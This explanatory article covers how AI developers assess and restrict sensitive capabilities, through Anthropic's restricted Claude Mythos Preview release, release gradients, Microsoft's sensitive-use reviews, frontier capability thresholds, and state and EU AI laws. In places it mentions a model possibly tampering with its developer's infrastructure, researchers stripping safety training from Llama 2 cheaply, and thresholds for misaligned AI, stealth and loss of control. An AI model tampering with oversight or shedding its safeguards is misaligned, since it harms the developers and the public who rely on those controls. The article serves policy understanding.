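# Impact Assessments and Restricted Access for Sensitive AI Capabilities in Company Governance

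## How companies came to assess and restrict their own AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) mostly decide for themselves which of their systems' capabilities to offer to everyone and which to hold back. Sensitive capabilities are those that can do serious harm when someone misuses them or when a customer uses them wrongly on other people, such as identifying strangers from photographs, copying a voice, finding security flaws in software or helping with dangerous biology. Companies handle them mainly through impact assessments and restricted access. An impact assessment is a written, reviewed account of who a system may affect, how it may harm them and what the company will do about it. Restricted access means releasing a capability only to approved users or for approved uses. Both are largely self-regulation, in which a company or industry sets its own rules and enforces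 them on itself.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

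- What can the system do? In Anthropic's tests it found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and it wrote working attacks for some of them without human help.
- Who may be harmed? Mostly people who would never touch the model, such as patients and bank customers whose records sit on the flawed software.
- What does the company tell users? It published a system card, a developer's report on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards.
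- Who gets access? Only the chosen organisations, and under terms that limit them to cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long and describes a model that almost nobody could use. It was the first card the company had issued for a model without a general commercial release. Outsiders could check little of the case for withholding the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but he still thought the caution was justified. He confirmed one of the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported by tracing it to a recent repair in code about 27 years old in the OpenBSD operating system.

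### Models, systems, uses and safeguards

A model is the trained core of an AI product, and its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A system is the product the customer uses, which combines the model with an interface, filters and connected tools. A use is what a particular person does with the system in a particular setting. Unlocking a phone and searching a crowd for a suspect may rely on the same face recognition model, but an error does far more harm in the crowd search, and the people scanned never agreed to it. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022), which the company applies to its own products, has teams document the limits of each model but requires them to show evidence of fitness for each intended use.

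A company can also change the risk a model poses without changing the model itself. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release (what a developer makes available) from access (what people can in practice use). Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000. A simple chat window, by contrast, lets people with no technical skill use a model, including those with malicious intent.

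Many sensitive capabilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A defender who wants to repair a software flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both have to find it first, so refusing everyone access also hinders defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cybersecurity, argues that developers tend to judge a cyber capability by its worst uses without asking whether defenders could safely adopt it. Meanwhile, attackers may steal or build a comparable model, or use an open one, and defenders fall behind. The report proposes a sliding scale in which developers promote access to weaker capabilities, manage access to stronger ones, and by default deny the strongest to all but a few defenders. One of its worked examples, a small trusted group that a developer convenes to reduce software vulnerabilities, closely resembles what Anthropic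 set up ten months later.

Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, but filters and monitoring run on the company's servers, so they do not cover a copy of the weights run elsewhere.

### The range of release options

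| Option | Who can use the model | Control the company keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff | Full control over use, changes and withdrawal | Google's image generator Imagen, when first announced |
| Selected partners | Organisations the company picks | Contract terms, monitoring, power to cut off access | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Vetted applicants | Anyone who applies and passes a check of identity, organisation and purpose | The same technical controls, over users it knows less well | Microsoft's face recognition service, from June 2022 |
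| General service with safeguards | Anyone who accepts the terms | Filters, monitoring, usage limits and account bans, but no check of purpose beforehand | ChatGPT |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run a downloaded copy | Licence terms; no means of monitoring or recalling a copy | DeepSeek v3 |

The controls listed for partners and applicants are designed for models that the company hosts. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out a widely used scale with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, with training data and code included. The levels mainly reflect how much of the system the developer makes available. Developers can separately choose to screen users, which Solaiman calls gating, for both downloads and hosted services. Gated downloads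 can still leak because approved users can pass the files on. A planned sequence of releases can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Closed release, however, hampers outside audits and concentrates power in the few companies able to build such systems.

Keeping a model in-house shuts out malicious customers, but the model itself could still harm the company. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. The company first held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because it worried about damage to its own infrastructure. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic describes heavy internal use for coding and generating data, and analyses the danger that a model with powerful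 access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions.

The biggest step in the range of access options is from hosting a model to publishing its weights, the only step that is not at least partly reversible. A company that hosts a model can slow a user down, investigate, revoke access, update its safeguards or retire the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. The paper cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Another team stripped the protections from a closed, hosted model through the customisation service its developer provided, but the developer of a hosted model can detect such an attack and shut off the account.

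Toh and Jain want regulators to keep the most capable models off public download sites, but they acknowledge the drawbacks. Open weights let people run models privately on their own machines, audit them independently, adapt them to neglected languages and depend less on a handful of suppliers. In 2024 a US government review found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights.

### Governing uses: from environmental review to Microsoft's Standard

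Current company practice developed from two traditions. One governs uses of AI that affect people's rights, such as facial recognition, voice cloning or screening job applicants. The other governs capabilities that could cause mass harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons.

The main instrument of the use-based tradition, the impact assessment, came from older fields. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) cites a professional definition of it as a structured way to consider how a proposed action will affect people and their surroundings while there is still time to change or abandon it. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made such assessments compulsory for federal actions. According to *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), they have force because a developer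 whose project falls under the law needs an assessment before it can get a permit, and people harmed by the decision can sue the agency that accepted the assessment. Such lawsuits, over harmful projects in already polluted and disadvantaged areas, helped bring about an executive order requiring agencies to weigh environmental justice.

The other models came from privacy and human rights practice, and *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) traces the assessment now in European AI law to both. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that finds a high risk in its handling of personal data must consult the data protection authority. The reference point for human rights is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* of 2011.

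In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Reisman, Schultz and colleagues extended impact assessments to automated decisions by public agencies. They proposed that an agency disclose each system before acquiring it, assess it for bias and other harms, invite public comment, let outside researchers examine it, and give affected people a way to challenge the result. They noted that data protection assessments, by contrast, are not made public. Canada later required its agencies to complete a checklist version, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, while Facebook and Google commissioned human rights assessments of their own products. Microsoft followed in 2023 with *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies*, in which the law firm Foley Hoag studied what the company licensed to US police.

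Companies left out much of the original procedure when they adopted impact assessments for themselves. As in the original method, Microsoft's teams must complete an assessment early and get it approved before development starts, but the company's own compliance process names the reviewers. No permit depends on a voluntary assessment, and outsiders have no agency decision to contest in court. *A relationship and not a thing* holds that the structure of accountability matters more than what the document must contain. If that is right, we can learn more about a company's assessments from who has the power to reject them than from the template.

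Published company methods were also scarce. Stahl and colleagues found 38 usable guides to AI impact assessment by September 2021, and only five came from companies or industry bodies. Others may have existed privately. The reviewers had written to 242 organisations looking for unpublished guides.

Microsoft built its programme over five years. By its own account, it set up an advisory committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts in 2017, adopted six principles in 2018 and later created an Office of Responsible AI. It introduced a first Standard internally in autumn 2019. In *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, Microsoft (2022) describes how experience with products shaped the next version. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones, and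 Microsoft concluded that its own testing before release had covered too narrow a range of speakers. The harm in that case came from ordinary use rather than misuse. A review of the company's voice-cloning service, which raised fears of impersonation, led it to restrict customer access.

Microsoft published version 2 of the Standard in June 2022 and explained why it had written rules that no legislature had asked for: "Laws and norms had not caught up with AI's unique risks or society's needs." At the same time, it began requiring customers to apply to use face recognition. Face detection, which finds a face in an image without identifying the person, stayed open to every customer, according to the blog for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

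### Governing capabilities: from GPT-2 to thresholds

The capability-based tradition had an early test in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had built it in four sizes and feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore released them one at a time: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

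OpenAI used the intervals to gather evidence. Four universities and institutes studied the model under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface, an early form of restricted access. One looked at how readily people believed machine-written disinformation, another at use by extremists, and the other two at bias and at detecting the model's text. OpenAI's staff also monitored online forums. They saw discussion of misuse, mostly by people with little technical understanding, but found only a few explicit plans and no direct misuse in public forums. State-backed groups, which were the most likely to have the means to misuse the model, were also the hardest to observe.

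What the delay achieved is unclear. The absence of visible misuse, for which the evidence is OpenAI's own, could mean that the precaution worked, but it could equally mean that the model was never very dangerous. The episode does show that withholding a model can work only briefly when others know how to build the same thing. Before the nine months were over, student researchers in Munich and at Brown University had each replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided against publishing, but the Brown group published a similar model, partly to prove it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller versions.

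Limited release still became more common. Solaiman, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, later surveyed systems from 2018 to 2022 and found large companies moving towards closed models after GPT-2. Safety was one possible motive among several, since a closed model is also easier to sell. Her survey also shows that OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 when it announced the model, and that Google kept Imagen fully closed, as DeepMind did with its language model Gopher. This contradicts a popular comparison, made by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, that Mythos Preview was the first model since GPT-2 to start with no public release. The blogger's account of the companies' reasons is better supported. OpenAI acted in 2019 on a general worry about what fluent text might do, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws in specific software.

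Developers have since tried to settle such matters in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all define these thresholds, and the companies test each model to see whether it has reached one.

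### Where the traditions meet

In the use-based tradition, reviewers start with the people a customer will use the system on. They focus on ordinary customers and ordinary errors, so their natural remedy is to approve some uses and forbid others. In the capability-based tradition, reviewers start with the most damaging thing a model could help anyone do. They focus on a small number of malicious users, and their remedies are stronger safeguards and access for fewer people. Each type of review can miss harms that the other would catch. A face recognition service may fall far below a threshold for mass harm and still lead to a wrongful arrest, while a form that asks customers about their intended use will not stop an attacker who lies.

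General-purpose models have brought impact assessment and restricted access together, because the same model may screen job applicants and search code for flaws. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview covers biological weapons, cyberattack, political bias and the wellbeing of users. The tests of everyday behaviour are in an appendix because so few people would have the model. Anthropic restricted access because of a capability, and the partners given access also agreed to a limit on how they use the model.

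Anthropic withheld the model at its own discretion after seeing what the model could do to other people's software. Anthropic notes in the system card that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it judged the catastrophic risks it tracks under that policy to be low.

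## What the law requires and what it leaves to the company

No US statute required Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, and none set the terms on which its partners could use it. But since January 2026 California has required the largest developers, including Anthropic, to publish a safety framework and a report on the risks of each new model, even one they share with only a few partners.

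Most of the duties companies face in December 2026 are to assess their models, publish documents and report serious incidents. Companies still decide for themselves who gets access. European law goes further with a few outright bans, and Illinois requires companies to get consent before scanning anyone's face.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
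| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, on similar definitions | Similar documents; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, on similar definitions | Similar documents; incident reports within 72 hours; a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
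| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Private organisations that collect face scans, voiceprints or fingerprints | Publish a retention policy; get written consent first; never sell the data | 2008 | $1,000 for a negligent breach, $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, payable to the person affected |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of tools that influence decisions on jobs, housing, credit and similar matters | Developers document uses and limits; users notify people and offer human review | 1 January 2027 | Up to $20,000 per violation |
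| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone who markets or uses a banned system in the EU | Keep out of the banned practices | 2 February 2025; two more bans from 2 December 2026 | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority | 2 December 2027 | Left to national law in the Act as adopted |
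| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model; above the higher level, also test it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Frontier model laws in three states

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and signed SB 53 a year later. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the role of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and may change them if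 it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company that offers a model to 50 approved customers must therefore publish the same report as one that sells to everyone. The report must list the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. The company may redact details that would expose trade secrets or endanger security.

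SB 53 is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition therefore excludes most harms from face recognition. Its wording also seems to exclude cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help, which are much of the danger in a model like Mythos Preview. The reporting duty is similarly narrow. If an approved customer used a restricted model to steal company records, the developer would probably not have to report it to the state.

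New York's version gives companies less time to report. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have power to make rules under it. Those rules could eventually require more than California does.

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require independent audits. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Auditors must pass a conflict-of-interest screening, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the auditor's task as checking compliance with the rules on frameworks. An auditor could therefore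 confirm that a company followed its own access rules without judging whether those rules were strict enough.

All three laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so companies must comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

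### Biometric data and automated decisions

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act is much older than the frontier laws and has more force against face recognition, because people whose data a company takes can sue without waiting for a regulator. The American Civil Liberties Union used it against Clearview AI, which had built a face search engine from billions of photographs on the internet. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide, and to Illinois state and local agencies, including police, for five years. The statute does not list permitted customers, and these limits came from a lawsuit over consent after Clearview had already sold the product.

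Colorado moved in the opposite direction, repealing its original AI law before it took effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. That law would have required annual impact assessments and reasonable care from developers and users of high-risk systems. Under the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a developer must give business customers a statement of intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, and must keep records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after allowing 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement, which funds two-fifths of one position. When the governor signed the bill in May 2026, a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still have delayed the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's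 *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The Colorado law also gives developers a reason to write restrictions down. It does not cover a general chatbot if the usage policy forbids using it for decisions on matters such as jobs or loans and nobody markets or configures it for that purpose. In discrimination cases, a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. A clear list of forbidden uses therefore protects the company even if it never checks what customers do.

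### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act is the only law in the table that bans particular AI practices outright. Since February 2025, for example, it has barred companies from building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. It has also barred them from using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

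Two more bans, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which guide interpretation, state that a company may still develop the underlying technical capability. It may not market a system made for either purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without adequate safeguards. Suitable safeguards could include refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. A company that sells a product for making intimate images must distribute it in a way that lets the company reliably collect and prove the consent of the person shown. Of all the provisions in the table, this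 comes closest to a rule on how to release a sensitive capability.

The same amendment postponed much of the rest. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the main duties for high-risk systems would have applied. For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes remote face recognition and the screening of job applicants, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027. Developers of these systems will then have to run a risk management process that accounts for foreseeable misuse.

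The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 follows the same timetable. The organisation using the system, such as a city council or a bank, must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be harmed, how people will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong. A developer that only sells face recognition does not have to carry out this assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation already requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing, including large-scale use of face data to identify people.

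For general-purpose models, companies can rely on a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. Those that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance another way. For the most capable models, the Code lists four risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. One of its example safeguards is to limit access to vetted users at first and widen it gradually. The company still decides whether to use that safeguard and what the vetting involves.

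### The voluntary federal review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to take three steps:

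1. Ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
2. Give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to select the partners that get early access.

The 30 days apply before a restricted release as well as a public one, so a programme like Project Glasswing would start after the government's review. The order also provides for officials to help choose partners, a decision the state laws leave entirely to the company. But it expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, and developers can legally decline to take part. The government can still use other powers, and on 12 June it issued a separate order against Anthropic's models.

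Companies outside the programme cannot easily tell what taking part involves. The administration finalised the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had not published it by 13 October. On that date, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the framework as a de facto licensing system. That description may prove right if companies come to feel that they cannot refuse to take part, but no one can check it against a published text.

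### What the company still decides

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue wants to offer 50 security firms a model that finds software flaws in December 2026. If the model exceeds California's computing threshold, the developer must have a published framework and issue its report by the time the first firm gets access. If the developer also sells in the EU and the model exceeds the EU's threshold, it must test the model and reduce systemic risks. From 1 January, it will have 72 hours to report a critical incident in New York or Illinois.

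None of these laws determines how many customers, if any, should have access. The developer may require proof of identity and a description of each project, or only an email address. US sanctions lists do exclude certain people and organisations from almost any American product, but they have little to do with what the model can do.

California's legislators gave companies this discretion deliberately. In the findings that open SB 53, they wrote that they intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". There is a reasonable case for this, since developers know their models best and a list of dangerous capabilities would quickly become outdated. But a careless company can comply by publishing a weak policy and following it.

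### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

At the end of September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, but several areas of law can turn such promises into enforceable obligations.

SB 53 directly holds large developers to their own safety frameworks. A developer that fails to follow its framework, or misstates its compliance, risks the same $1 million penalty as one that publishes no framework. If it commits in the framework to giving only vetted users access to a certain model, the vetting becomes a legal duty. A restriction that a company adopts outside its safety policy, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, falls under this penalty only if the company also puts it in its framework. The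 rule may therefore encourage companies to promise less. Breaches may be hard to see from outside, so the law protects safety staff who report them to the Attorney General.

Contract law mostly helps the parties to a contract. A customer can enforce what the company promised in its terms, and the company can enforce its usage restrictions against the customer, but a stranger whose face the customer scans usually has no contract with either. An outsider may succeed if the company made them a specific promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo*, a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs, and a Yahoo executive told her the company would remove them. The profiles were still up two months later. In 2009 a federal appeals court let her sue on that promise. It added that a general monitoring policy would not have been enough and that Yahoo could have disclaimed any intention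 to be bound.

Consumer protection law covers promises a company makes to the public. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and in 2021 it acted against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had said it would not apply face recognition unless users switched it on. According to the Commission, the feature was on by default for most users outside Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU, and they could not turn it off. Everalbum might have avoided this deception claim if it had made no promise about face recognition. It had to delete the face data it had taken without consent and the algorithms it had built from users' photos.

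Securities law also protects investors against misleading statements. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over its disclosures about the misuse of user data. A researcher with access to Facebook's developer platform had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, against Facebook's rules. For more than two years after learning of this, Facebook told investors only that such misuse might happen. An AI company that described its vetting as effective while knowing that approved customers were abusing the model could face a similar charge, provided the facts mattered to investors.

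Under the 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office, which supervises many systems built on general-purpose models, can also make a company's commitments legally binding if the company offers them during an investigation. For example, if a company offered to restrict a capability to approved users, the Office could hold it to that offer.

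## Deciding which capabilities need special review

A large company launches far more AI features than its experts can examine closely, so it needs a quick way to pick out the ones that could do serious harm. Because the law leaves most of this sorting to the company, a product that staff misclassify may reach customers without anyone examining it closely.

Companies can decide what needs special review by how a system will be used, as Microsoft does when it looks for sensitive uses, or by whether it crosses a capability threshold. Some do both. For example, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarifies the company's requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and the company has separate thresholds for catastrophic risk.

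### Microsoft's sensitive and restricted uses

Microsoft gives a project extra review if its foreseeable use or misuse could have any one of three effects. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives an example of each:

- A consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare.
- Significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts in an industrial workplace.
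- A restriction or violation of human rights, as with AI cameras in public spaces that could limit freedom of assembly.

A use can be sensitive even when its purpose is good. For example, a safety alert protects workers, but someone who relies on it may get hurt when it fails. The criteria also cover misuse, so a team has to consider how customers might violate the company's terms.

Sensitive uses can go ahead after review. Restricted uses are on a separate list, which Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes and updates periodically. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) defines them as uses under specific restrictions, typically on development or deployment, but this definition does not specify which uses are on the list. Microsoft also classifies foreseeable uses as unsupported if it did not design or test the system for them, or if it advises customers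 to avoid them.

Under version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, each product team does the initial screening of its own system. The team compares the system with the definitions of restricted uses, then answers prompts in the impact assessment form to find out whether it has a sensitive use. If it does, the team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI.

For generative AI, Microsoft has since made the sorting more mechanical. Employees answer a few factual questions, and an automatic process routes them to the requirements that fit their product. This makes sense because optimism is less likely to skew an answer about whether a product remembers its users than one about whether it could harm them. The process also lets people with no background in AI risk do the first sort.

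From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. Staff have submitted over 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019, so almost a quarter of them came in that year. More than 30% of the sensitive-use reviews concerned agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Nearly 30% concerned solutions built for particular customers, and of those nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services. Custom work should be easier to sort than a general product, since the team knows who the customer is and what the customer wants.

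These counts measure workload. They do not show how many projects reviewers refused, changed or approved as submitted, or how many sensitive projects teams never reported. The last number matters most for judging the sorting, and a company could estimate it by asking someone outside the teams to re-sort a random sample of projects the teams had classed as ordinary.

### Capability thresholds at four developers

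Thresholds apply to a model regardless of how customers plan to use it. OpenAI tracks a capability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existed before, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three such areas. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover overlapping areas.

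| Company and version | Chemical, biological and similar weapons | Cyberattack | Other areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic training; at a higher level, replacing the scarce experts that a novel weapon requires | No threshold in this policy | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tracked | Tracked, with High and Critical levels | AI self-improvement |
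| Google, April 2026 | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm at severe scale; a lower level for significant harm | Help with high-impact attacks that adds to expected harm at severe scale | Harmful manipulation; AI research; stealth and situational awareness |
| Microsoft, wording of April 2025 | Significant help for someone seeking to develop and use such a weapon | Significant help for someone seeking to carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Advanced autonomy; a 2026 update also covers manipulation and loss of control |

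The companies word their thresholds differently. For cyberattacks, OpenAI sets its High level at a model that can "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. For biology, Anthropic sets its lower threshold at a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

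The first part of OpenAI's threshold concerns what the model produces, so testers can have it attack a well-protected computer and see whether the attack works. Anthropic's biology threshold is much harder to measure because it depends on how much a model helps a person, and nobody can let a volunteer finish a biological weapon. Evaluators have to infer the model's effect from partial tasks and then judge whether the help was significant.

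Google's cyber threshold is vaguer than either. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", where uplift means help beyond what people could manage without generative AI. Two careful testers could disagree about whether the same results show "sufficient" uplift or "severe" harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found this problem across the industry when they scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The study predates the Anthropic and Google versions in the table, but Google's wording still has this weakness.

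Defining a threshold in more detail helps only up to a point. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) revised its higher biology threshold. A model now crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model to develop and deploy a new weapon capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have needed. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

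Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, which fits with the company making its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview outside that policy. Anthropic addresses the definitions in laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the policy does not cover everything the company must assess.

Companies may also have to act before they know whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical cyber threshold, the level above High. In another announcement, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High.

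### Three products sorted both ways

Suppose a company sells a door lock that opens when its camera recognises a resident. A reviewer using Microsoft's criteria would consider who has to use the lock. In a private house, a failed match is mostly a nuisance, since the owner chose the lock and probably has a key. If a landlord installs it in a block of flats, tenants whose faces it often fails to match may be locked out at night, and the landlord could use its records to track their movements. Because these harms to safety and privacy are foreseeable, the landlord's version should be reviewed as a sensitive use.

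Neither version of the lock would trigger special review under any of the four companies' thresholds. A small face-matching model doesn't help with weapons or cyberattacks, and its developer would probably never test it against thresholds written for the most advanced models.

Threshold testing works better than Microsoft's three sensitive-use criteria for a model that writes working exploits. The criteria cover effects on people's legal status, safety or rights, and the developer may describe the model as a tool for programmers to test their own software, which suggests none of those effects. A reviewer who imagines a customer attacking a hospital could still call it a sensitive use. But capability tests, unlike the criteria, can distinguish a model that spots simple coding mistakes from one that can break into a well-defended network.

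Those tests can still miss a weaker model that does a lot of damage. A model that can only exploit known flaws in badly maintained systems would not meet the part of OpenAI's High level that concerns unknown flaws and well-defended targets, but a criminal could use it against thousands of small clinics. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so it would have to rely on its usage rules or a separate decision for either model.

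A companion chatbot that remembers its users is harder to classify because the harm may build up slowly. A user may come to depend on it, or follow its bad advice during a crisis. Microsoft's criterion on psychological injury covers these harms, and the company has since added a Sensitive Interactions Policy for AI interactions that involve open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation across sessions. The policy requires techniques that stop the system from behaving like a person, limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and stronger safeguards for young people.

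The closest threshold is Google's level for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. A chatbot that makes some users more isolated would probably fall well below that. It would not fit OpenAI's criteria for a tracked capability either, at least where the harm is gradual and people can recover from it.

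### Why sensitive products slip through

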